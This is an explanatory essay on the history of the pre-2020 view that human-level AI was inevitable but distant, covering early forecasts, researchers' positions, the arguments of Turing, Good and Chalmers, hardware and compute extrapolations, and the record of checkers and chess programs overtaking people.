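# The belief before 2020 that human-level AI was inevitable but distant, and what AlphaGo did to it

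## What "inevitable but distant" meant and who believed it

In the decades before large language models, many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) believed that machines would one day match people at every mental task, and that this day was a long way off. The two beliefs had different evidence behind them, and a researcher could hold either one without the other. People often treat them as a single opinion, and often trace it to AlphaGo, the program from the British company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

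Human-level AI goes by several names. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system that can do practically any mental task a person can do. Surveys of researchers often use *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) instead, whose definition varies between surveys. For instance, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Narrow AI* is a system for one task or a small family of tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could not have beaten a three-year-old at tic-tac-toe, as *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) noted.

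A *neural network* is a program made of many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer tunes on data. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, a central figure in the method's development, explained how it works to Robinson (2016), in *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*. Each simulated neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and sends out a value that depends on the total. When an untrained network is shown a picture, the wrong neurons respond. A learning rule then adjusts the weights to bring the network's answer closer to the one its builders wanted. *Deep learning* uses this procedure with many layers of neurons. *Reinforcement learning* trains a program by rewarding outcomes instead of supplying the right answers. In 2013 DeepMind published results from a program that had learned seven Atari video games this way, with no instruction except to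 improve its score. A *large language model*, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, is a neural network that has learned to predict text.

### Three meanings of "inevitable", and a very wide "distant"

Sometimes "inevitable" meant only that human-level AI is physically possible. The field began from that idea. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) conjectured that every feature of intelligence could "in principle" be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. This doesn't imply that anyone will build such a machine, since many possible machines are never built.

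A stronger claim is that people are sure to build it so long as research continues. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general form of this claim the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares the future to a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to predict, but who will predictably have reached her destination after five. On this view, one can be confident that a technology will arrive while knowing very little about when. Müller and Bostrom included a version of the condition that research continues in their survey question, so their figures measure belief in the conditional claim and cannot show whether respondents thought anyone could stop the research.

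A third claim was that nobody could stop human-level AI. This is a claim about politics and motives, so a lasting ban would refute it without showing that such AI is physically impossible. Bostrom argued in the 1990s that people would probably create superior machine intellects even without a guarantee that they would be harmless, because commerce and government would find them irresistible. In 2015, Bostrom asked Hinton why he continued research that he expected political systems to abuse, and Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". After ChatGPT's release, Hinton said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that it was "far too late" to stop AI.

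People used "distant" even more loosely. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a poll of people at three AI conferences in 2018, in which the median respondent gave even odds that AI would be able to do 90 per cent of paid human tasks within 25 years. The paper also describes a 2016 survey in which the median was 45 years for HLMI and 120 years for a question about all jobs, although the two questions were supposed to be logically equivalent. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford told The New Yorker that AI was "eons away". "Distant" could therefore mean within the lifetime of the speaker or their students, or after all of them had died.

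### Early promises and funding collapses

The founders of the field did not think their goal was distant. The Dartmouth proposal asked for ten men and two months, in the hope of a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including language, forming abstractions and machines that improve themselves. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", and that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

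The statistician I. J. Good began with a view close to the reverse of "inevitable but distant", since he expected a useful artificial brain fairly soon, if ever. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful one would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or about 13 to 30 years. That estimate assumed somebody would manage it within the next century, which he thought only more likely than not. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far beyond any human intellect to about 1994, give or take ten years.

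Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, examined the original texts of these predictions. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but found that people commonly exaggerate it. The early field was too optimistic, but its predictions varied more than later accounts suggest. Simon's much-quoted 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do comes from a passage in which he also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough environments and face-to-face service. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, and the journalist who quoted him also got Alan Turing's name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider thought people and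 computers might work as partners for 10 years or 500. In a 1972 poll of computer scientists, only about a quarter expected adult human-level AI within twenty years.

Funding for AI fell in stages. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine translation of general scientific text existed or was in prospect, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on simple neural networks, and support for that line of work dwindled to almost nothing. The British government ended AI support at all but two universities on the basis of a 1973 report by James Lighthill, at about the time that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also cut back. Histories of AI often call this period the first "AI winter", but Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, counts roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

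Both accounts can be right, because the boom was in *expert systems*, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge of one subject. R1, for example, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, describes how narrow such programs were. MYCIN, from 1974, diagnosed blood infections better than practising doctors, provided that its users observed its limits. It had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none for patients, hospitals or death.

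Expert systems also disappointed many of their backers, and by then researchers had largely divided the problem of human-level AI into pieces such as vision and speech. John McCarthy, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, disliked this. In a lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, he complained that slow progress and the demand for useful products had led many to redefine AI in ways that sometimes excluded human-level intelligence. Müller and Bostrom describe general AI as having become "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most research.

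Neural networks regained prominence in 2012, when Hinton's students cut the error rate on a standard image-recognition test from 26 per cent to 16. Within a few years the figure was about 4, as he recalled in *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ* (Maclean's, 2016). AlphaGo followed in 2016, and OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020. Most researchers would soon be unable to treat human-level AI as someone else's concern.

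### Why researchers kept the goal and dropped the date

People could still believe that human-level AI was possible after each of the early programs failed. A program that worked only in the laboratory showed that the job was harder than its builders had thought, but it was no evidence that the job was impossible.

The predicted dates fared worse, because some tasks that seemed easy proved hard. Some of the first researchers thought that the essence of great chess would also be the essence of human thought, but even picking up a ball turned out to need an overwhelming amount of computation. In 2007 McCarthy observed that programs had some abilities that children acquire only as teenagers but still lacked others that two-year-olds have. Nobody could list everything that was missing, so it was hard to estimate how long the work would take.

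Researchers also had their reputations to protect. The AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that his field had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". When money returned in the 1980s, some researchers who remembered the previous round of funding warned younger colleagues against overclaiming. A wrong date could embarrass the whole field, and declining to give one had no downside, particularly for people whose work on speech or vision would be useful regardless of when human-level AI arrived. Roger Grosse, an AI researcher at Toronto, told the New Statesman (2023) that for most of his 17-year career it "hardly even made sense to talk about human-level AI".

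This explanation rests on histories and recollections. Muehlhauser knew of no survey of expert timelines between 1972 and 2005, and his own study was short. Researchers who say nothing about human-level AI may think it is distant or impossible, or may not think about it at all. Grosse's remark sounds most like the last. "Inevitable but distant" is a safer description of the researchers who answered timeline surveys from about 2005 onwards than of the field in the previous thirty years.

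### Four positions

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, thought human-level AI was fairly near. In 2011 he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50 per cent. His view was unusual, and he later told TIME that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, had both thought him "pretty crazy".

Hinton thought human-level AI was coming but far off. In 2015 he told Bostrom he expected it "no sooner than 2070." In December 2016, nine months after AlphaGo's victory, he still expected computers to surpass the brain eventually, but said it might be a very long time before they understood poetry, jokes or satire as well as people do. He expected a long wait because he believed human-level ability would require as many parameters as the brain has synapses, the adjustable connections between neurons. The brain has about a thousand trillion synapses, while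 the largest networks of 2016 had about a billion parameters.

A millionfold gap is about twenty doublings, so the time needed to close it depends on how fast networks grow. Hinton expected them to reach a trillion weights within five years. At that pace, they would close the remaining thousandfold gap in another five, by about 2026. He also allowed that a trillion weights might be enough if the artificial learning rule was better than the brain's. But he did not extrapolate to a date himself, and when Maclean's pressed him for a timeline, he said "more than five years" and refused to go further. The size gap was a reason to think human-level AI had not yet arrived, but on Hinton's growth figures it was not a reason to put it as late as 2070.

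Others thought computers would never reach human-level intelligence. The physicist Roger Penrose argued this from results that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing obtained in the 1930s, which show that in certain areas of mathematics no algorithm can guarantee to solve every problem. People solve problems in those areas all the time, so Penrose concluded that they must be doing something no computer can. This summary comes from McCarthy, an opponent of the argument, who answered that people cannot guarantee to solve every such problem either. His answer seems to me decisive against the argument in this short form.

 

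The philosopher John Searle objected on other grounds. He argued that the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine is incoherent, but this doesn't rule out a machine that does all the work of an intelligent one. People other than philosophers also answered "never". At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth, the organisers asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, a stricter test than doing most jobs, and 41 per cent of those voting chose "never".

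McCarthy was certain that human-level AI would arrive but did not know when. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) asked whether we would ever reach it and answered "Sure." On when, he wrote "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." Muehlhauser traced the same range to a 1977 article, so 27 years of research had not changed it. McCarthy thought the field needed fundamental new ideas, and nobody could predict when those would come. He did not think more hardware would solve the problem, since the computers of the 1970s were, in his view, already fast enough if only people knew how to program them.

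McCarthy and Hinton disagreed about whether the missing ingredient was size or ideas. Researchers can measure a gap in size and extrapolate, but they can't do that for missing ideas. By November 2020 Hinton was combining the two views. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Deep Learning is Going To Be Able To Do Everything*, he said deep learning would be able to do everything, but only after "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". Other researchers shared McCarthy's reluctance to predict a date. When the writer Martin Ford asked 23 people for the year by which AGI would be at least 50 per cent likely, for a book of interviews published by Packt, five declined to guess and most of the rest wanted their guesses kept anonymous.

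Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would never arrive and a 25 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2030.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical arguments about brains and computers bear on whether human-level AI is possible, but they provide almost no evidence about when it will arrive. The record of game-playing programs shows how machines passed people in particular domains and whether they stayed ahead. Extending that record to all other domains requires a further argument, the *overtaking argument*, which holds that once machines pass people in one domain they stay ahead, and that other domains will follow until none is left.

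DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in December 2015, both before AlphaGo became public in January 2016. Their founding documents can therefore help test whether AlphaGo created the belief, though people who start a company to build AGI are a poor guide to what the average researcher thought. The AlphaGo experiments show what one narrow system could do and how it did it. Remarks from the time show who changed their minds, but journalists chose whom to ask. Surveys better reflect what ordinary researchers thought, but many of those invited never reply, and small changes of wording can move the median by decades. Events since 2020 are a much stronger test of "distant" than of "inevitable", because a prediction that something will happen eventually has no deadline.

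## The theoretical case that human-level AI would eventually be built

Some people expected human-level AI without having seen a program come close to it. They reasoned from general facts about machines, brains and research, and their arguments are short enough to write out as numbered premises.

### What would follow from the first intelligent machine

The mathematician Alan Turing put an early version to a society in Manchester. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, reasoned roughly like this:

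1. People can build a machine that learns from experience.
2. With suitable teaching, such a machine could imitate the human mind very closely.
3. Machines of this kind would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.
4. So they would soon outstrip human powers, and at some stage we should expect them to take control.

In Turing's plan for teaching the machine, it would communicate by typewriter and spend most of its time on games such as chess and Go. Its schoolmaster would know nothing about its inner workings, so that nobody could cheat by building the answers in. He would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. To make a choice, the machine would look up what it had done in similar situations and how well that had turned out. This is close to what researchers now call reinforcement learning.

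He also answered the objection from Gödel's theorem. He granted that a machine for proving theorems would sometimes run forever on a question that a mathematician could settle. But mathematicians also make mistakes, and he thought they couldn't sometimes find new methods without doing so. His machine would make mistakes too, and would occasionally produce new and interesting statements.

The weak point is the claim that someone can build the machine. Turing called this his "contention", doubted that it could be proved, and assumed it "for the sake of argument" when he discussed the consequences. He thought that once such machines existed, they "would not take long" to overtake people, but he gave no estimate of when they would exist.

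I. J. Good made the last step tighter. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.

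A machine that designs better than people do could presumably design something better than anything people can design. If people designed that machine, it could therefore design one better than itself. This argument supports the first step of self-improvement, assuming that greater intelligence leads to better design, but it doesn't establish whether people will build the first machine.

The scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since having children is an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that if someone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He expected the ultraintelligent machine to use a vast artificial neural network and to learn as a child does, through reward and punishment. He thought a simulation of a whole brain might cost a hundred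 billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron.

Good doubted that anyone would pay to build an ultraintelligent machine. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million Keyneses. He thought its builders would be lucky to raise a thousandth of one Keynes, or £100 million, before building it.

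Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He listed this among conclusions he described as primarily his own opinions, and he did not derive the date from his argument about design. The century ended without such a machine, which counts against his forecast but does not weaken his argument about what one could do.

### The brain as proof that it is possible

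The usual reason for thinking that someone can build the first machine is that general intelligence already exists, in human heads. The philosopher David Chalmers set this out more carefully than most. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. His overall argument is that human-level AI will exist before long, that AI beyond the most intelligent human will follow soon after, and that AI far beyond that will follow soon after in turn. Each step carries the qualification "absent defeaters". Only the opening step concerns human-level AI itself, and he gives two arguments for it. One is about copying the brain:

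1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

To emulate the brain here is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. The other argument is about how brains came to exist:

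1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

The second line of argument is that evolution has no intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster than evolution did.

One objection to the argument is that the brain is not a machine. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but sees little evidence that non-physical processes affect behaviour in ways that nobody could emulate. Roger Penrose thinks the brain does things that no algorithm can do, but he attributes this to quantum processes in a mechanical system. The argument does not require human-level AI to be an ordinary computer, so engineers could in principle use the same processes. John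 Searle doubts that a machine could really think, but Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour.

Even the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of AI's most persistent critics, saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being. But he denied that a digital computer following rules could do the job. Chalmers answers that a brain that doesn't follow symbolic rules may still be another kind of mechanism, such as one like a neural network.

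The premises about human capacity are much less certain. Physics may allow a simulation of the brain that no one can afford to run, or that no one can set up because they can't measure a brain precisely enough. To support the claim that people will manage to build one, Chalmers points to the general progress of science. This is reasonable, but far weaker than the evidence that the brain is physical.

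The evolutionary argument has a similar gap, because evolution may have needed enormous luck to produce intelligence. Chalmers mentions this possibility, which is hard to dismiss because people could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced them, however rare such planets are. Evolution's success on Earth therefore proves that intelligence can arise from physical processes, but is poor evidence that this is easy.

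### "Before long", "defeaters" and the train with no brake

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, which is deliberately conservative because most advocates of the idea talked about decades. He uses "soon after" to mean within decades.

A *defeater* is anything that prevents intelligent systems, whether people or machines, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give a talk on the argument and complained on the website of the IEET, a think tank, that "absent defeaters" just meant absent anything that might get in the way. That would make the argument empty, but the paper's definition is narrower. Chalmers would be wrong if researchers worked on the problem for a thousand years and never found the right algorithms, but not if governments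 enforced a ban on the research.

A more popular version came in June 2016, three months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Harris (2016), in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a TED talk by the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris, told doubters that they had to find something wrong with one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
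2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. People do not stand at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.

He concluded from these assumptions that people will eventually build machines more intelligent than themselves. The first assumption restates the existence proof, and the third matters only for whether machines would stop at the human level. The case for human-level AI therefore depends almost entirely on the second.

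Harris thought that only something like a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid could permanently stop people improving their machines. He said the train had left the station and there was "no brake to pull". Chalmers was less sure. He thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines might choose not to continue, or might stop others from continuing, and he claimed only that AI would arrive if nobody stopped it.

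### Does steady progress get there?

Harris also said that "the rate of progress doesn't matter", because any progress is enough. He was replying to researchers who found it reassuring that superintelligent AI was 50 or 100 years away. He called this a non sequitur, since nobody knows how long it would take to learn to build it safely. Borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he said that people would not simply wait if aliens announced that they would arrive in 50 years.

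Progress need not be fast. An improvement of 1 per cent a year, if it continues, doubles performance in 70 years and multiplies it a thousandfold in about 700. But Harris was wrong that *any* progress will do. If machines improve by 10 per cent in one period, 5 per cent in the next, 2.5 per cent in the one after, and so on, they get better forever but never become more than about 21 per cent better than they were at the start. Chalmers uses this sequence for machines that design their own successors, but the same arithmetic applies when human engineers design them. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

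Progress in AI could also lead to something other than human-level AI. Dreyfus pressed this objection, which he called the fallacy of the first step and credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. A program's early success doesn't prove that its method will lead to general intelligence, just as climbing a hill doesn't prove that the climber will eventually reach the sky. MYCIN could have kept getting better at diagnosing blood infections without ever acquiring the concept of a patient.

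Many AI researchers did not take Dreyfus seriously. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) particularly ridiculed Dreyfus's suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. But even if Dreyfus was wrong about ping-pong, his argument about hills could still be right.

Dreyfus's point seems correct as an objection to extrapolating from early programs. It weakens the existence proof much less, because the brain is a working example of general intelligence rather than a promising first step towards it. Researchers whose approach stalls can also try another, as they did when they returned to neural networks. The objection mainly undermines predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, since nobody can tell partway through whether an approach will succeed. Chalmers concedes that every path to AI had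 proved surprisingly difficult, and that many of the failed predictions had not been obviously unreasonable, so their failure should make people revise their beliefs substantially.

Another doubt is whether intelligence is a single scale. Harris described a spectrum with a chicken near the bottom, his audience further up and the mathematician John von Neumann beyond them. Machines don't fit on it very well, since a calculator is better at arithmetic than von Neumann was but lacks the chicken's ability to walk.

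Chalmers shows that the explosion argument works without a single scale of intelligence. It requires some ability, perhaps programming, that helps those who have it create systems with more of it. It also requires the abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, to increase along with it, and he says whether they would is an open question. If there are many scales, machines may pass people on some of them decades before others, and there may be no particular day when they reach human level. This is why the overtaking argument proceeds one domain at a time.

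### Why the arguments give no date

None of these premises includes a rate of progress. Teaching a machine as Turing proposed might take a year or a thousand years to work, and Harris explicitly said that speed was irrelevant. Chalmers stipulated the timescale of "within centuries".

People who accepted much the same reasoning therefore predicted very different dates. According to Chalmers, Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had predicted in 1996 that the intelligence explosion would come by 2021, an estimate he later withdrew. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers himself would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. His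 view was close to "inevitable but distant", although he was far from certain.

### How Moravec got a date from the eye

Predicting when human-level AI would arrive required measuring how far there was to go and how fast the gap was closing. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did this for computer hardware in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job.

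Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He started with the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. He multiplied that by 100,000 because the whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

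The scaling is the doubtful part. Moravec scaled by size, but he also gave the number of neurons: 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. Scaling by that ratio, which is only 1,000, would lower the estimate to a million MIPS. Moravec thought that Deep Blue supported his higher figure. Its chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of the fraction, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

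Even a large error in Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed would change his predicted date by only a few years, because computing power grows exponentially. If it doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, an error of a factor of 100 is less than seven doublings and moves the date by less than seven years.

His economic assumption made more difference. He expected supercomputers to be powerful enough within a decade, but doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. So he asked when a $1,000 computer would be powerful enough. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, and reaching 100 million MIPS takes between 26 and 27 doublings. That would happen in 2017 if computing power doubled every year, in 2030 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2043 if it doubled every two years. Moravec predicted that home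 computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

Moravec knew that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at this and found a few centuries more believable. He replied that their test was unfair. From 1960 to 1990, he said, the computers available to AI programs had stayed at about 1 MIPS, because as prices fell researchers got cheaper and more numerous machines instead of more powerful ones. He reckoned that even 100 MIPS only matched a housefly. John McCarthy held the opposite view, that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough. Hinton's experience supports Moravec's view. He told Maclean's that learning algorithms from the 1980s had disappointed people because they lacked computing power and data.

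Still, matching the brain's computing power is not enough to make a machine intelligent. In his later article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected computers with that much power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years after he expected the hardware to exist. Chalmers rejected hardware extrapolation as a guide because he thought software was the main bottleneck and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

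### Twenty doublings

Hinton's comparison of brains and neural networks allows a similar calculation. The brain has 10^15 synapses, and the largest networks in 2016 had 10^9 parameters, so the number of parameters would have to double about 20 times to match the number of synapses.

Computing power had traditionally doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. At that rate, 20 doublings would take 40 years and end in 2056. But OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how many calculations went into training the best-known AI systems, and found that the largest totals had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate, the same 20 doublings would take a little under six years and end around the close of 2021.

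Neither answer is a forecast, partly because Hinton said only that human-level abilities would not come until networks had as many parameters as the brain. They could come later than that. On his assumption the calculation gives the earliest date, which would be earlier still if fewer parameters are enough.

The faster rate is also for the wrong quantity, because OpenAI measured computation and Hinton was counting parameters. OpenAI calculates the computation for a training run by multiplying the work the network does on each example by the number of examples it sees. The work per example grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If a network a million times larger also needs a million times as many examples, training it takes a million million times as much computation, which is 40 doublings rather than 20.

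| Assumption | Doublings of computation | At two years each | At 3.4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 parameters, a thousandth of Hinton's figure for the brain | 10 | 20 years | 2.8 years |
| 10^14 synapses, Moravec's figure for the brain | 17 | 33 years | 4.7 years |
| 10^15 synapses, Hinton's figure | 20 | 40 years | 5.7 years |
| 10^15 synapses, with training examples growing in proportion | 40 | 80 years | 11.3 years |

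Uncertainty about the brain affects the projected date less than uncertainty about how fast computing power grows. Moravec and Hinton differed tenfold on the number of synapses, which shifts the date by about seven years if computing power doubles every two years. Changing the doubling time shifts it by decades.

Nobody knew how long the fast trend would last. OpenAI thought no one should be confident that it would stop soon, and its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, used the trend to argue that near-term AGI was plausible. But Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointed out that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion.

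Cost is one reason to take that seriously. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars, and that the world's total hardware budget was a trillion dollars a year. Without cheaper or better chips, a millionfold increase in computation would have cost more than that budget. The trend did slow soon afterwards. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the computation in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas OpenAI's rate implied about ten doublings.

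## What earlier games showed about machines overtaking people

The overtaking argument consists of two claims. The *within-domain claim* is that once machines pass the best people at a task, they stay ahead and their lead grows. Anyone can check this against match results and ratings. The *across-domain claim* is that machines will do this in one domain after another until people are best at nothing. This is an extrapolation, because it concerns things machines can't yet do, and wins at games support it only to the extent that other human abilities resemble games.

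Games researchers were extrapolating in this way long before AlphaGo. In August 1994 the program Chinook kept its world title at checkers (draughts). Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta, who led the team that wrote it, predicted that machines would begin to dominate "many more areas considered exclusively human" (Brown, 1994, *Computer program beats human race at draughts*).

### Checkers

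In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that adjusted its own scoring of positions as it gained experience. In 1963 it won a single game against a capable player. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reports that people exaggerated this result over the years until some claimed that checkers was solved.

Schaeffer's team started the checkers program Chinook in 1989 to challenge the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Chinook relied on *tree search*, looking ahead through possible moves and replies before each move. It searched at least 19 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and had a database of endgame positions with their exact results.

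Tinsley won his first title match against Chinook, in London in 1992. University of Alberta's *1992 Man vs. Machine World Championship* gives the score as four wins to two, with 33 draws. University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship* reports that Tinsley withdrew from the rematch in Boston because of illness after six draws. Chinook then tied 1–1, with 18 draws, against Don Lafferty, the second-best human player. Schaeffer called the title meaningless because Chinook had not beaten Tinsley for it. Chinook beat Lafferty in January 1995, by one win to none with 31 draws, but Tinsley died that April.

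By 1996 the checkers program Chinook was much stronger than any living player, and in 2007 its builders announced that they had solved the game. They had worked backwards from the end to find the result of each of the 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and forwards from the start until every line of play that mattered reached one of those positions. This gave them a strategy that never loses from the standard starting position.

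This proves part of the within-domain claim for checkers, since nobody will ever beat a program that follows the strategy. But it also limits the machine's lead, because perfect play by both sides is a draw, so a person who makes no mistakes will draw with any machine. Strong players were already close to that limit in 1992, when 33 of the 39 games were draws.

### Chess

Chess has a much longer record and a better measure of strength. An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength from which one can compute the expected score between two players. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score per game is

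E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 0.5 each, and a player who is 400 points ahead expects 0.91.

In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the research group AI Impacts used these ratings to trace the history of computer chess. It puts a human beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The first complete chess program, which Alex Bernstein wrote at IBM in 1957, played at about 800. That figure comes from a graph by Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source for it.

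Chess programs won some amateur tournaments in the 1970s, but none approached the skill of a grandmaster, according to *Deep Blue*, a history on IBM's website. Deep Thought, which students at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1980s, was the first program to defeat a grandmaster. It lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1989, according to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*. IBM hired Deep Thought's builders, and their next machine, Deep Blue, could examine 200 million positions a second by 1997.

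| Match | People | Programs | Score, people first |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| May 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2.5–3.5 |
| October 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| October 2004 | Three grandmasters | Hydra, Fritz, Junior | 3.5–8.5 |
| November 2005 | Three former world champions | Hydra, Fritz, Junior | 4–8 |
| November–December 2006 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

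Deep Blue's famous victory over Kasparov in 1997 is weak evidence that machines had overtaken people at chess. Its score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points, and the match would have been tied if Kasparov had drawn the last game. Kramnik, the next champion, tied a match with a program five years later. AI Impacts estimates that machines overtook people in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list and the best human rating was 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the date a year earlier, with a program called Shredder.

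In the 2004 match between people and chess programs, the only person to win a game was Sergey Karjakin, who was 14, ChessBase reported. A year later Ruslan Ponomariov beat the program Fritz, in what chess writers usually call the last win by a person over a top program in normal tournament conditions.

ChessBase's *Throwback Thursday* (2024) describes how Ponomariov was winning until he pushed a pawn two squares and realised he had forgotten the en passant rule, which let Fritz capture it. He wanted to resign. Fritz then played a bishop move that looked decisive but lost by force, because the refutation was further ahead than the program could search. In 2006 Kramnik did not win a game against Deep Fritz, and FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) reports that the computer won the match 4–2.

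After that the gap grew quickly. Rybka's 51-point lead over Kasparov in 2006 gives it an expected score of 0.57. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, which is 676 points above Carlsen's record and gives it an expected score of 0.98. Carlsen at his best could expect about two points from a hundred games, which might mean four draws and no wins. These figures are rough, because ratings on the Swedish list come mostly from games between programs and may not be comparable with human ratings.

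Chess programs' ratings show no sign of levelling off at the human level. The programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, while they were catching up with people, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. Chess therefore fits the within-domain claim very well. Go fits it less neatly, since people later found ways to beat programs that were far stronger than any professional.

### When a person and a program together were best

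People were still useful at chess for a while after machines passed the best human player. In 1998 Kasparov introduced *advanced chess*, in which each player consults a program but decides the move. A few years later organisers began to hold "freestyle" tournaments open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs running three ordinary computers won one of these in 2005, against a field that included grandmasters with computers. The amateurs were unusually good at directing their programs to the positions that needed deeper analysis.

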